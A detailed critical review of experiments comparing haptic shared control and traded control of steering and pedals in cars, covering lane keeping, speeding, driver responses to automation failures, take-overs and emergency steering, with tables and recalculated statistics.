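Another simulator experiment shows how much lane keeping depends on the strength of the motor. De Winter and colleagues take some of their figures from it. Thirty-two people drove at a fixed 100 km/h in a 3.6-metre-wide lane with no other traffic. The table gives their average distance from the lane centre.

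| Steering | Driver's hands on the wheel | Hands off |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.23 m | – |
| Shared, normal forces | 0.16 m | 0.29 m |
| Shared, doubled forces | 0.14 m | 0.16 m |

With normal forces, the driver and the motor together did better than either alone, as Abbink argues. With doubled forces, the motor alone did better than the average manual driver, and adding the driver improved the result by less than two centimetres. Drivers differed widely in how they used the stronger system. Some resisted it, while others almost let go of the wheel and came close to just supervising.

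Drivers rated their workload lower as the forces grew stronger. But they did not react measurably faster to red squares that appeared around the screen than they did in manual driving, so the ratings may have fallen more because driving took less physical effort than because drivers had more attention to spare.

### Following another car through the pedal

A haptic accelerator pedal pushes back harder as the gap to the car ahead shrinks. Researchers often judge it by how much the time headway varies, and count less variation as better. In the debate article, de Winter and colleagues list a 2008 experiment by Mulder and others among the modest benefits of shared control. Yet the standard deviation of headway they report is 0.23 seconds with the haptic pedal and 0.20 seconds without it, which favours manual driving. Either they swapped the two values or the example does not support their point.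 The difference is small either way, since a car at 100 km/h travels less than a metre in 0.03 seconds.

Other work from Delft suggests that the pedal makes following easier but not much more precise. In *A Two-Dimensional Weighting Function for a Driver Assistance System*, De Winter, Mulder and colleagues (2008) report that drivers in earlier research followed just as precisely while moving the pedal less. That research included Abbink's doctoral thesis, *Neuromuscular Analysis of Haptic Gas Pedal Feedback during Car Following* (2006), which traced some of the drivers' responses to spinal reflexes. These reflexes let the foot begin to yield before the driver consciously decides to slow down.

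De Winter, Mulder and colleagues had 14 people follow traffic on a simulated motorway at a headway of one second. In each 12-minute run, 21 cars cut in from the left lane. The researchers compared an ordinary pedal with three haptic ones. The simplest haptic pedal responded only to the nearest car, so its force jumped when another car cut in. A new design avoided the jump by responding to a weighted average of the cars ahead.

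The new pedal did not differ significantly from any of the others in following distance or precision. The debate article gives a standard deviation of 0.49 to 0.55 seconds for the haptic pedals and 0.48 for the ordinary one, and describes the haptic pedals' performance as slightly poorer, though "no clear difference" would be safer. When another car cut in ahead, average headway was shortest with the ordinary pedal, which suggests that the haptic pedals' forces helped drivers keep their distance.

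Variation in headway is also an ambiguous measure of safety. A driver who follows a lorry too closely, at a constant half a second, shows no variation, while one who drops back after a cut-in does. This experiment had so many cut-ins that some of the variation may come from sensible caution.

Comfort also matters because drivers can switch such a pedal off. Eleven participants reported forces from the simplest pedal that they could not explain or that were triggered by the wrong car, often one overtaking in the next lane. Five disliked losing full control when the pedal pushed back, and four said they were satisfied with the ordinary pedal because it left them in full control.

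*Development and Evaluation of a Distance Control Assist System* reports that drivers in a field test in real traffic braked less often with a pedal of this kind. However, the system also slowed the car automatically when it got too close to the one ahead, which may be why the drivers braked less.

### Drivers speed up when steering gets easier

Most experiments on shared steering fix the car's speed. This makes drivers easier to compare but prevents them from using the help to drive faster. Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017), in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, let 24 people choose their own speed on a 13.9 km simulated road. Cones marked a lane only 2.2 metres wide, leaving 0.2 metres on each side of the car, and a red dot appeared whenever the car hit one. The researchers told participants to drive as they normally would while hitting as few cones as possible.

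Each person drove manually and with three kinds of guidance. The first applied forces continuously. The second did the same up to 125 km/h, then reduced the forces to zero at 130 km/h. The third applied forces only when the car was about to leave the lane.

| Measure | Manual | Continuous | Continuous, fading at high speed | Near the lane edge only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 105.7 km/h | 113.3 km/h | 106.4 km/h | 108.3 km/h |
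| Average distance from lane centre | 0.087 m | 0.074 m | 0.074 m | 0.086 m |
| Time outside the cones | 7.2% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Reported workload, out of 100 | 48 | 33 | 33 | 42 |

Continuous guidance roughly halved the time drivers spent outside the lane, but they also drove 7.6 km/h faster. Abbink concedes that shared control does not remove this pitfall, known as behavioural adaptation. Fading the guidance forces prevented almost all of the increase in speed without making lane keeping worse.

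The fading version worked even though drivers seldom felt the forces fade. They stayed below 125 km/h 95% of the time, and 14 of the 24 never went faster than that. But during training, the researchers had made everyone drive above 130 km/h to feel the guidance disappear. Melman and colleagues suggest that the prospect of losing the guidance was enough to keep drivers from speeding, but could not tell whether the drivers chose this consciously.

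An earlier study by Mars and others found no significant difference in speed between 12 people who drove with haptic guidance and 12 who drove without it. People's driving speeds vary so much that a comparison between two small groups can easily miss a change of 7 km/h. Melman and colleagues avoided this problem by testing each person in every condition. However, their narrow lane and red dots made the benefit of guidance unusually obvious, which may have encouraged drivers to speed up. Each condition lasted only about 13 minutes, including training, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect would grow or fade over months of driving.

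### What the extra speed costs

Drivers went faster with continuous guidance than in manual driving, but they kept a larger margin from the lane edge. Their median time to line crossing, the time left before the car would leave the lane, was 1.9 seconds with guidance and 1.3 seconds without it, so they were less likely to leave the lane while the guidance worked.

Higher speed is more dangerous in situations where steering guidance does not help, such as when a stationary car is ahead. Suppose a driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. The car stops in about 91 metres from 105.7 km/h and about 102 metres from 113.3 km/h. If the obstacle is 91 metres away, the slower car just stops in time, while the faster one hits it at about 45 km/h.

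A rough estimate for crashes in general is possible with the power model, a traditional rule in traffic research associated with the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson:

crash rate ratio = (new average speed / old average speed)^k

The traditional exponent k is 2 for injury crashes and 4 for fatal crashes, although estimates vary. Average speed in the experiment rose by a factor of 113.3 / 105.7 = 1.072. Injury crashes would therefore rise by about 15% and fatal crashes by about 32%, if nothing else changed.

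To offset these increases, steering guidance would have to prevent 13% of injury crashes and 24% of fatal crashes at the higher speed. It can prevent only crashes that begin with a car leaving its lane. If these made up a third of all crashes, guidance would have to prevent about 40% of them to offset the extra injury crashes and nearly three quarters to offset the extra fatal ones.

These figures indicate only the possible scale of the effect. The power model describes how crashes change with the average speed of traffic on a road, whereas the experiment measured individual drivers in a simulator with no other cars and no danger. Real drivers also face speed limits and slower traffic, which would leave many of them little room to speed up. Still, the calculation shows that a moderate rise in speed could cancel much of the benefit of better lane keeping.

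This problem may have appeared in the last bend of the experiment, which was sharper than the others. A car could not physically take it at much more than 125 km/h. The two largest departures from the lane centre, 1.4 and 0.6 metres, came from drivers with continuous guidance, one of whom had entered the bend at 135 km/h. But these were only two drivers, and lane keeping in the bend did not differ significantly between the four conditions.

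### From lane position to crashes

Average lane position is a poor guide to how often a car leaves its lane. In the experiment by Melman and colleagues, guidance that acted only near the lane edge left the average position almost unchanged, at 0.086 metres compared with 0.087 in manual driving. Yet it cut the time outside the lane from 7.2% to 3.9%, nearly as much as continuous guidance did. Similarly, in the experiment with 32 drivers in a wider lane, support that acted only when the car strayed reduced the largest errors about as much as continuous forces of normal strength. For preventing lane departures, keeping the car centred may therefore matter less than correcting its position near the lane edge.

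Among products, edge-only guidance resembles lane keeping assistance, while continuous guidance is closer to lane centring. The edge-only version also produced no significant rise in speed. A system that scores worse on average lane position could therefore be as safe or safer, though only crash records can show how the products perform on real roads.

An ordinary lane also leaves far more room than Melman's cones did. A car 1.8 metres wide has 0.9 metres to spare on each side of a 3.6-metre lane. In the experiment with 32 drivers, the average participant driving manually strayed at most about 0.77 metres from the centre, so a typical driver stayed in the lane without help.

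The spread of lane positions is a poor basis for estimating how much real crashes would fall. In that experiment, normal continuous forces reduced the standard deviation of lane position from 0.248 to 0.185 metres. If lane positions followed a bell curve around the lane centre, this would cut the time outside the lane by a factor of more than 200. But the bell curve describes the small wobbles of an attentive driver, whereas cars often leave the road because someone has fallen asleep, looked at a phone or entered a bend too fast.

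The hands-off results are a better guide to what would happen if a driver dozed off than the averages with an attentive driver. A system that keeps the car in its lane when the driver lets go could prevent a crash that weaker guidance would only delay. But this requires stronger forces, which leave the driver less to do, and in the experiment they led some alert people to almost let go of the wheel.

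## Experiments in which drivers must correct the automation or take over

Abbink defends haptic shared control more for helping drivers catch the automation's errors than for improving lane keeping. To test this, researchers have to make the automation fail or hand control back to the driver, then compare how drivers respond under each form of control. Very few have done so, and Abbink co-authored most of these comparisons.

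### A motorcyclist in the car's path

George and colleagues ran the most direct test of a silent failure. At Delft University of Technology, 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets steered a simulated car along 1.4 km of two-way rural road with straight and winding stretches. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h and all other traffic at 40 km/h. In each drive, participants had to overtake nine vehicles by moving into the opposite lane, while five others came towards them. Participants had no working pedals, so they could avoid a collision only by steering.

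Each person drove once manually and then eight times with automation, four times under each form of control, in random order. The automation followed a path the researchers had recorded in advance. In every automated drive, this path led the car into the side of a motorcyclist, as if the system had failed to detect the motorcycle. The car gave no sound or light to warn of the error. A second motorcyclist rode nearby but never came into conflict with the car. The researchers changed the position of the motorcyclist in the car's path from drive to drive so that participants could not learn where to expect the conflict.

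With haptic shared control, drivers had to turn the wheel against the motor's pull and hold it there to avoid the motorcyclist. With traded control, the motor stopped pulling when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque, and started again only after the driver had relaxed for more than one second. A 100-gram weight hanging from the rim of an ordinary steering wheel would apply about that much torque.

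The one-second rule may have put traded control at a disadvantage. A car 4.5 metres long, travelling 10 km/h faster than a motorcycle, needs more than two seconds to pass it. A driver who swerved out and then relaxed could therefore have the automation steering again while still beside the motorcycle. Because the automation followed a fixed path, it would steer back towards the line that had caused the danger. Two participants associated traded control with unsafe lane changes near motorcycles. A system that stayed off until the driver pressed a button would avoid this problem, although the driver might forget that it was off.

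### Faster reactions, slightly larger margins

George and colleagues report the differences between the two forms of control in standard deviations, that is, relative to the overall variation between drives.

| Measure | With shared control | Difference in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Shorter | 1.33 | < 0.001 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer | 0.35 | 0.03 |
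| Highest torque applied by the driver | Lower | 0.57 | < 0.001 |
| Number of interventions | Higher | 1.37 | < 0.001 |
| Conflict between driver's and motor's torques | No detected difference | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Jerkiness of the car's movement | No detected difference | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Deviation from the automation's path | No detected difference | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Rate of steering reversals | No detected difference | 0.00 | 0.99 |

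Shared control improved reaction time much more than it improved the safety margin. If both measures followed bell curves, a randomly chosen drive with shared control would have a faster reaction than one with traded control about nine times in ten, but a longer minimum time to collision only about six times in ten.

One possible reason is that drivers sharing control started earlier but had to work against the motor, while those with traded control started later and met no resistance. Another is the way the researchers timed reactions. They measured from when the motor began to turn towards the motorcyclist until the driver's torque opposed the motor's, with shared control, or until the driver took authority away from the automation, with traded control. A driver already holding the wheel resists the motor through arm stiffness before making any decision, so some of the fast "reactions"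 may have been this resistance. It still helps by slowing the wrong manoeuvre, but it does not show that the driver has noticed the motorcyclist. The same resistance could override the traded system, but only if the driver's hands were on the wheel, and one participant described being physically disengaged from the wheel under traded control.

Time to collision is better evidence, because the researchers calculated it in the same way for both systems, from the movements of the two vehicles. But the difference in time to collision is also the least certain of the four differences they found. They made eight comparisons and accepted any p-value below 0.05. A strict correction for eight comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.006, which only the other three differences meet.

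George and colleagues take the larger number of interventions as a sign that drivers sharing control were more ready to act, but the way they counted interventions makes this doubtful. With shared control, every new moment of opposing torque counted as an intervention. With traded control, a driver who had taken over could not intervene again until the automation returned, so several corrections in a row counted as one. They had also expected less conflict with shared control and did not find it. The lower peak torque suggests that drivers sharing control pushed more gently, but they may have had to push for longer.

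Drivers with traded control spent more time in the opposite lane, by 0.46 standard deviations. Drivers who stayed there longer tended to feel safer despite the apparent danger from oncoming traffic, perhaps because they were leaving the motorcyclists more room. The researchers had made no prediction about time in the opposite lane and treat the result as exploratory.

### What the overtaking experiment leaves open

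The article does not report the number of collisions, although each automated drive contained an error that would have caused one if the driver had not intervened. Average safety margins cannot replace that count, because a form of control with a longer average time to collision could still produce more crashes if a few drivers reacted very late.

George and colleagues ran the experiment to develop a measure of meaningful human control, the principle that people should keep real control over an automated system and responsibility for what it does. After each drive, participants rated their experience from 1 to 10. They reported more control, safety and trust with haptic shared control, but felt about equally responsible with both systems. Unexpectedly, drivers who reacted later reported having more control, so a driver's sense of control is a poor substitute for a measure of safety.

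The researchers call their results preliminary. The participants were 23 to 36 years old and were students or staff at the university, or their contacts. They knew that the automation might cause collisions, and they drove for only about 14 minutes in the main experiment. Both controllers were deliberately basic. The shared version did not adapt its path to the driver, and the traded version gave no warnings or take-over requests. Drivers also had no brake pedal, though braking is an obvious response when a car is heading for a motorcycle.

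The manual drive cannot be used to judge whether either system was safer than no automation, because it always came first, when participants had the least practice, and it contained no failure. All the drives used the same kind of road and traffic, so the experiment cannot show whether the advantage of shared control grows or shrinks as the driving environment becomes more complex.

### Ten drivers and a failure in a bend

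Abbink's most striking example in the debate comes from an older and much smaller study. In *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation*, Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008) had ten people aged 18 to 59 drive a motion simulator at the German Aerospace Center. The road was winding, with one lane in each direction and a speed limit of 50 km/h. Participants steered with a sidestick, a joystick that could push back against the hand.

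The researchers modelled the controls on horse riding. In the "loose rein" mode, the automation did most of the driving by applying strong forces to the stick, but the driver had to add some force to take bends and to speed up. In the fully automated mode, the driver could let go of the stick. At the end of each person's last run, the automation failed in a bend. All five people using full automation left the road, while all five using the loose rein stayed on it, although some briefly crossed into the opposite lane.

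De Winter and colleagues write that the automation in this experiment failed silently just before a bend, and that the drivers who shared control then kept their lane. According to the original report, the failure came with a warning sound and happened in the bend, and not all of these drivers kept their lane. The experiment therefore tested an immediate take-over with a warning. It does not show how well drivers notice an error without one. Under full automation, every driver left the road despite the warning, a worse result than the retelling suggests.

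The automation failed in a bend, which also favoured the loose rein, because drivers in that mode had to push the stick in bends and so were already steering. They would have been doing much less on a straight stretch. Drivers with full automation may also have been looking elsewhere. In runs with a visual search task on a side screen, they solved 35.2 searches on average, compared with 6.6 in manual driving. Flemisch and colleagues do not say whether anyone was doing this task when the automation failed.

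If the form of control made no difference, a split of five to none would occur in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments. The difference is probably real for this stick and this bend, but its size is unknown, because five recoveries among five drivers are compatible with a true recovery rate as low as about one in two. Flemisch and colleagues call the data preliminary and advise caution.

### Sharing control after a take-over request

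Shared control can also help a driver who has not been driving. Van Dintel (2019) tested this in *Highly Automated Driving*, a master's thesis at Delft supported by the simulator company Cruden. Thirty people played Angry Birds on a touchscreen in a moving simulator while the car drove itself at 100 km/h along a straight three-lane motorway. Every one and a half to two minutes, a stationary car appeared in their lane, and a beep and a flashing icon signalled them to take over. The signal was meant to come either five or seven seconds before they would reach the car. Each person did this ten times with each form of control, for a total of 600 take-overs.

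The two versions were identical until the driver steered or braked. The automation then switched off in the traded version, but in the shared version it dropped to a weaker level and kept guiding the driver through the steering wheel. When the driver's steering seemed likely to take the car across a lane line, the guidance moved its target to the next lane and supported a four-second lane change.

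Drivers had to apply a steering torque of more than 2 newton-metres to switch off the traded version, ten times the threshold that George and colleagues used. Experiments on "traded control" can therefore differ greatly in how easily drivers take back control of the steering. If the threshold is high, the driver has to overpower the motor, but if it is low, an accidental touch can switch the automation off.

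Drivers reacted about equally fast with shared and traded control. With five seconds' notice, they took an average of 1.98 seconds with shared control and 2.07 seconds with traded control. With seven seconds' notice, the averages were 2.69 and 2.55 seconds. Van Dintel expected this, because the guidance could help only after the driver had responded.

With shared control, drivers then moved out of the stationary car's path earlier, swerved less sharply and varied less from one lane change to the next. But they also passed closer to it, probably because the guidance changed lanes too slowly for the time available. A driver who had five seconds' notice and took two seconds to react had three seconds left, while the guidance was steering a lane change that took four. Drivers who wanted to move over faster had to push against the guidance, and the opposing torques were indeed higher with five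 seconds' notice than with seven.

In *Transitioning back from sae-l3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control*, a conference paper on the experiment, Van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues (2020) conclude that the guidance seemed to hinder drivers slightly in following their preferred path. They recommend guidance that adapts to the situation. The automation here was wrong only about how fast to go, not where, but this was enough to make it resist a driver in a hurry.

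### Four collisions against one

Unlike George and colleagues, van Dintel reports collisions. Drivers hit the stationary car four times with traded control and once with shared control. In all five cases, the driver had failed to respond to the request in time. The two versions behaved the same way until the driver responded, so the difference is not evidence that shared control prevented crashes.

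Drivers in the two versions also did not get equal notice. Because of an error, 45 of the 150 traded take-overs that should have given seven seconds' notice gave only five, so the traded version had about 195 short-notice take-overs and the shared version had 150. Even with equal notice, chance alone would produce a split of four to one or wider among five collisions more than a third of the time.

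Before comparing safety margins, van Dintel replaced the data from the five collisions with each driver's average from the other take-overs. The reported margins therefore describe only successful take-overs. They show how shared control changes an evasive manoeuvre but do not measure how often a distracted driver fails to make one.

The task was also easier than many real take-overs. Participants knew from the instructions that they had to change lanes to the left, and they met the same obstacle every time. On the road, a driver returning from a game would first have to work out why the car had requested a take-over and whether to brake or steer. Steering guidance cannot support that decision unless the automation can already make it, in which case the car may not need to hand over control.

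### A disagreement on a test track

*Resolving Driver-Assistance Disagreements* (Petermeijer, Sakuma and others, 2022) reports the test-track drive past a parked car that Petermeijer cites in the debate. It was still a manuscript in preparation when de Winter and colleagues described it. A strength of the experiment is that both forms of control used the same software, so any difference between them comes from how driver and automation interact.

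The automation was following its intended path, so this was a disagreement between driver and automation rather than a failure. The debate article does not give the number of participants, the passing distances or the number of collisions, so the drivers' preference for shared control is evidence about acceptance and not about crash risk.

An earlier field study, *Field Testing of Tele-Operation versus Shared and Traded Control for Military Assets* (Metcalfe, Alban and others, 2010), compared three ways for soldiers to control unmanned systems. De Winter and colleagues count it among the few studies that tested shared and traded control side by side, but they do not report its results. The results would in any case have limited relevance to car drivers, because a remote operator usually sees the surroundings through cameras, feels none of the vehicle's movements and is in no danger from a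 crash.

### Why recovery is not a crash rate

The results on automation failures support a narrow version of Abbink's argument, that drivers who are already steering respond sooner when the automation goes wrong. Holding the wheel alone was not enough in the Gothenburg experiment. The loose-rein drivers also had to steer, which may explain the difference, but they heard a warning and the Gothenburg drivers did not. A direct test would expose drivers who steer and drivers who only hold the wheel to the same unannounced error.

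Shared control had a fairly clear advantage on a winding rural road with oncoming traffic and a mixed result on a straight motorway. This pattern also seems to fit the theory that shared control is better suited to harder driving, but any of several other differences between the two experiments could explain it instead. The motorway drivers got a warning and the rural drivers did not, and the experiments used different controllers and measures.

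None of the experiments can give a crash rate for real roads, because the researchers chose how often the automation failed. In the overtaking experiment, it failed once every 1.4 km, which is too often for a system on sale. Drivers who seldom meet a failure are likely to miss a larger share of them, so multiplying the share missed in a simulator by the failure rate on real roads would probably underestimate how many failures drivers miss.

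The effect on the estimate can be large. Suppose that a system makes a dangerous error once in 50,000 km and that alert participants in a simulator miss 2% of these errors. They would then crash once in 2.5 million km. If drivers on the road missed 28%, the share who crashed in Gothenburg, they would crash once in about 180,000 km, or 14 times as often. The advantage of shared over traded control in the simulator could also disappear if both drivers who share control and those who supervise stop paying attention after months of use, or grow if only those who supervise do.

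Researchers can keep a failure surprising by letting the automation fail only once per person, as Flemisch and colleagues did, but they need many more people. An experiment would need about 130 drivers in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the crash rate from 28% to 14%. Repeated failures reduce the number of people needed, since 24 people with four failures each provide 96 failures for each form of control. But even if drivers avoided a crash in all 96, the true share of failures that end in a crash could still be around 3%. The uncertainty would be even larger because failures experienced by the same person are not independent.

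Experiments that study only the automation's errors also omit the driver's errors. George and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their experiment so that the person outperformed the automation, and they call for tests in which the automation outperforms the person. For example, a car may detect a vehicle in the blind spot just as the driver starts to change lanes. The driver could then cause a crash by overruling the automation, even though overruling it saved the motorcyclist.

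## Emergency steering with reliable and faulty automation

A driver who can overrule the automation can do so even when it is right. This matters most in a sudden emergency, where software reacts within a fraction of a second and a startled person may freeze, brake or grip the wheel. Researchers have studied this problem in cars that steer around obstacles automatically, because steering can still avoid a crash when it is too late to brake. At 60 km/h, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 20 metres to stop, even with no reaction time, but it may only have to move sideways by about its own width to miss an obstacle.

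### One second to steer

Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, tested 48 people aged 20 to 30 in a driving simulator at the University of Michigan. The car travelled at a fixed 60 km/h on a two-way road, and participants could not brake. Occasionally a pedestrian, a deer or another vehicle came from the right and stopped in the middle of the lane, 17 metres, or about one second, ahead. The automation, off until then, steered left round the obstacle and returned the car to its lane.

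Sixteen people used each of three versions:

- Decoupled steering: the front wheels followed only the automation. Drivers could feel the motor and turn the steering wheel, but this had no effect on the car.
- Strong guidance: the steering wheel stayed connected to the front wheels, and the motor pulled it towards the automation's target with a stiffness of 18.46 newton-metres per radian.
- Weak guidance: the same, with a stiffness of 5.96 newton-metres per radian.

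De Winter classifies the decoupled version as traded control and the other two as haptic shared control, though Abbink would exclude emergency systems from the comparison.

The researchers told participants that the automation would always help, and it did for the first eight obstacles. It failed in the last drive. For half of each group, it did nothing when an obstacle appeared. For the other half, it steered into oncoming traffic although the lane ahead was clear.

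| What the automation did | Collisions, decoupled | Collisions, strong guidance | Collisions, weak guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered round the obstacle | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 (5%) | 29 of 128 (23%) |
| Did nothing | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Steered into oncoming traffic | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

When the automation worked, all three versions differed significantly, and every collision came from the driver's influence on the steering. When the automation steered wrongly, weak guidance led to significantly fewer collisions than the other two versions. Strong guidance was hardly better than having no control. Drivers with strong guidance said they had recognised the error but could not overpower the motor in time.

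In the trials where the automation did nothing, the motor was off, so its stiffness could not help or hinder anyone. Any difference between the groups must therefore come from what drivers had learned to expect. Drivers with decoupled steering said they had relied on the automation, and they reacted late or not at all. This fits the worry that drivers stop acting when their input is never needed, but with eight people per group the difference was not significant.

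These trials also give reason to doubt that weak guidance reduces collisions. Drivers with weak guidance hit 25% of obstacles when the automation did nothing and 23% when it helped. Eight trials are too few to conclude that the guidance was useless, and the experiment had no manual condition for comparison.

Drivers with decoupled steering took back control about as quickly as the others once the car had returned to its lane, although they had been expected to be slower. Some participants found strong guidance sudden and aggressive, and a few of their cars swung beyond the far edge of the road, which the collision counts do not include. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that these drivers first resisted the motor, then stopped resisting when they saw the obstacle.

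### Why stiffness works both ways

The spring formula for the steering wheel explains most of this pattern. Suppose the automation aims for 45° to the left and a startled driver tries to hold the wheel straight, with an arm stiffness of 6 newton-metres per radian. The simulated road adds a self-centring pull with a stiffness of about 2. Rounding the motor's stiffness to 6 for weak guidance and 18.5 for strong guidance gives:

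weak guidance: 45° × 6 / (6 + 6 + 2) = 19°

strong guidance: 45° × 18.5 / (18.5 + 6 + 2) = 31°

The driver's stiffness is assumed, but the comparison does not depend on its exact value. If a pedestrian is in the way, turning the wheel 19° may be too little to get past, and the stronger motor overcomes a harmful reflex by turning it 31°. But if the lane is clear and a lorry is coming the other way, the driver is right to hold the wheel straight, and the same 31° takes the car towards the lorry. The driver would have to be almost four times as stiff to bring the wheel back to 19° against the stronger motor.

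To hold the wheel completely straight, a driver would need to apply 4.7 newton-metres of torque against weak guidance and 14.5 against strong guidance. On a wheel 38 centimetres across, this is like holding up a weight of 2.5 kilograms hung from the rim with weak guidance, and almost 8 kilograms with strong guidance. Most adults can pull that hard, but they may not be able to do so within half a second of an unexpected jerk.

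Stiffening a motor that responds only to the wheel angle suppresses both the driver's harmful reflexes and their justified corrections. Changing the stiffness therefore reduces collisions in one kind of situation and increases them in the other. Whether this saves lives depends on how often each kind of situation occurs.

### The same conflict in a real car

Engineers at the German Aerospace Center found the same conflict when drivers, unlike those in Michigan, did not know they were testing an emergency system. *Interaction design for automation initiated steering manoeuvres for collision avoidance*, by Hesse, Schieben and colleagues, describes a test-track experiment with 45 people who believed they were trying out a new kind of steering. While they were driving at 50 km/h, an obstacle suddenly blocked half of their lane, and the automation began to steer 1.6 seconds before the car would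 have hit it.

In *Interaction design of automatic steering for collision avoidance* (Heesen, Dziennus and colleagues, 2014), all 15 people driving manually hit the obstacle, as did all 15 whose steering wheel stayed connected while a motor turned it. They braked and did not steer, and the motor moved the car on average only 9 centimetres further sideways than in manual driving. In the third group, the car ignored the driver's steering for the first half second, and only one of 15 drivers hit the obstacle. The paper notes that most drivers brake in such situations even when steering would be better.

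The researchers then made the automation swerve the car for no reason at 30 km/h. All 15 drivers with connected steering held the car to within 0.85 metres of its path. None of the 15 with decoupled steering did, and their cars moved 1.82 metres to the left on average, far enough to leave the lane. These drivers could regain control by steering against the manoeuvre after half a second, but that was too late to prevent the swerve from taking them out of the lane.

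In an earlier simulator experiment by Hesse and colleagues, a medium-strength motor turned the steering wheel with up to 9.9 newton-metres of torque. When a car appeared ahead at 100 km/h, 18 of 30 drivers with this support still crashed, compared with all 10 without it. When the motor steered for no reason, 20 of the 30 strayed more than 0.85 metres to the left. Drivers differ in how firmly they hold the wheel, so the same motor can be too weak to help some of them and too strong for others to stop. Two brief tugs on the wheel before the manoeuvre seemed to help. In the false alarm, four of 10 drivers who felt the tugs strayed that far, compared with nine of 10 who heard a beep.

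### Advice that drivers ignore

In *Correct and faulty driver support from shared haptic control during evasive maneuvers*, Mulder and Abbink (2011) report that drivers with 1.4 seconds to avoid an obstacle hit it in 21.2% of cases when steering manually, 15.2% with working haptic support, and 64.7% when the support failed.

Mulder and Abbink compare the 64.7% with 100% for full automation, which makes sharing look forgiving. But a failed automated car hits everything only if nobody corrects it, and a supervising driver might sometimes do so. The comparison with manual driving is less flattering, since faulty support tripled the hit rate. If the support worked in a proportion R of emergencies, it would match manual driving when

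15.2 × R + 64.7 × (1 − R) = 21.2

which gives R = 0.88. On these figures, a driver is better off without the support if it fails in more than about one emergency in eight.

Much weaker forces avoid this danger but may not help. In *Road-Departure Prevention in an Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Situation* (Katzourakis, de Winter and colleagues, 2014), 30 people had to swerve round a row of pylons at 50 km/h, through a 2.5-metre gap between the pylons and the edge of the road. The support predicted the car's position 0.7 seconds ahead and responded if the car was about to leave the road, but it took no account of the pylons.

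| Support | Runs that left the road | Runs that hit a pylon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 29.5% |
| Advisory force on the steering wheel | 57.5% | 20.3% |
| Automatic correction of the front wheels | 0.95% | 43.3% |
| Both | 0.48% | 44.4% |

The advisory force had no significant effect on the car's path. Its stiffness was at most 0.5 newton-metres per radian, about a twelfth of that of the weak guidance tested in Michigan, so it would hardly have moved even relaxed arms. Katzourakis and colleagues had rejected stronger forces because people in preliminary tests found them too controlling. The researchers suggest that drivers in an emergency carry out a steering movement they have already planned, largely ignoring what they feel through the wheel.

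Correcting the front wheels directly almost eliminated road departures, but drivers then hit more pylons. Drivers normally steer left to get round an obstacle and then right to straighten up. The automation had already begun the turn to the right, so drivers who steered right as usual turned too far and had to steer left again. Katzourakis and colleagues had explained the system and let everyone practise beforehand, which drivers in a real emergency would not have done, yet the changed link between steering wheel and front wheels still seems to have confused people.

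This system combined shared and traded control. Drivers steered freely within the road, but the automation overrode them at the road's edge. The automation worked as designed, and the higher rate of pylon hits came from a danger it could not detect. Counting only road departures would have made the system look nearly perfect.

### Who covers for whom

Shared control does much better when there is more time to react. In *Who's the Boss?*, Bhardwaj and colleagues gave 11 people about four seconds to avoid each obstacle, instead of one second. They drove a simulated military vehicle at 36 km/h along a winding track with ten cylinders on its centreline. In each run, the driver could not see two of the cylinders and the automation could not detect two others, so each could compensate for what the other missed.

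The experiment compared five driving modes. In manual control the driver drove alone, and in automatic control the automation did. In "autopilot", the automation drove until the driver pressed a button on the wheel. In "active safety", the driver steered until the automation predicted a collision and took over through a stiff motor. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both steered continuously.

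| Driving mode | Both could detect the obstacle | Only the automation could | Only the driver could | All obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0% | 100% | – | 20% |
| Automatic | 0% | – | 100% | 20% |
| Autopilot | 2.5% | 6.1% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| Active safety | 1.5% | 28.8% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Haptic shared | 0.5% | 4.5% | 3.0% | 1.8% |

For manual driving, the first column includes every obstacle the driver could see. The automation drove alone in only three runs, which had 30 obstacles, while each of the other modes had 330.

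Every combination of driver and automation avoided most of the obstacles that one of them had failed to detect. Sharing control prevented many more errors than it introduced, but the combinations did hit nine obstacles that both could detect, whereas neither had hit any such obstacle when driving alone.

Active safety did badly when only the automation could detect the obstacle. Drivers saw an empty road, felt the wheel turn and held on to it. They hit 19 of these 66 obstacles, compared with 3 of 66 with haptic shared control, even though the motor was stiffer with active safety. Stiffness alone therefore does not determine whether the driver or the motor controls the steering. Drivers who had felt the motor steering throughout the run seem to have accepted its pull more readily than those who felt it only in an emergency.

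The one-second experiment offers limited evidence about shared control. Its automation was off until an obstacle appeared, so both kinds of guidance resembled active safety more than the continuous steering that Abbink recommends. The case for traded control is also limited, because a car with an ordinary steering column cannot disconnect the driver from the steering. De Winter and colleagues acknowledge in a note that their figures assume a decoupled wheel and that drivers might otherwise resist.

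Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that autopilot performed worst when the automation missed an obstacle and that haptic shared control performed best overall. The collisions support this only weakly. Autopilot drivers hit one of the 66 obstacles that the automation missed, and drivers sharing control hit two. Autopilot drivers did, however, avoid the obstacles less well. They began to move aside 8.3 metres before the obstacle, compared with 9.7 metres with haptic sharing, a delay of about 0.14 seconds, and they swung out further. The delay did not matter at 36 km/h, but it might at motorway speed.

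The participants also knew that the automation would miss two obstacles in ten, so even the autopilot drivers had good reason to watch the road.

### Collisions per 1,000 emergencies

In the debate, de Winter used the one-second experiment to estimate how many collisions each system would allow in 1,000 emergencies. He assumed that the automation works in 99% of them and steers wrongly in 1%:

- decoupled: 990 × 0/128 + 10 × 8/8 = 10 collisions
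- strong guidance: 990 × 6/128 + 10 × 7/8 = 55 collisions
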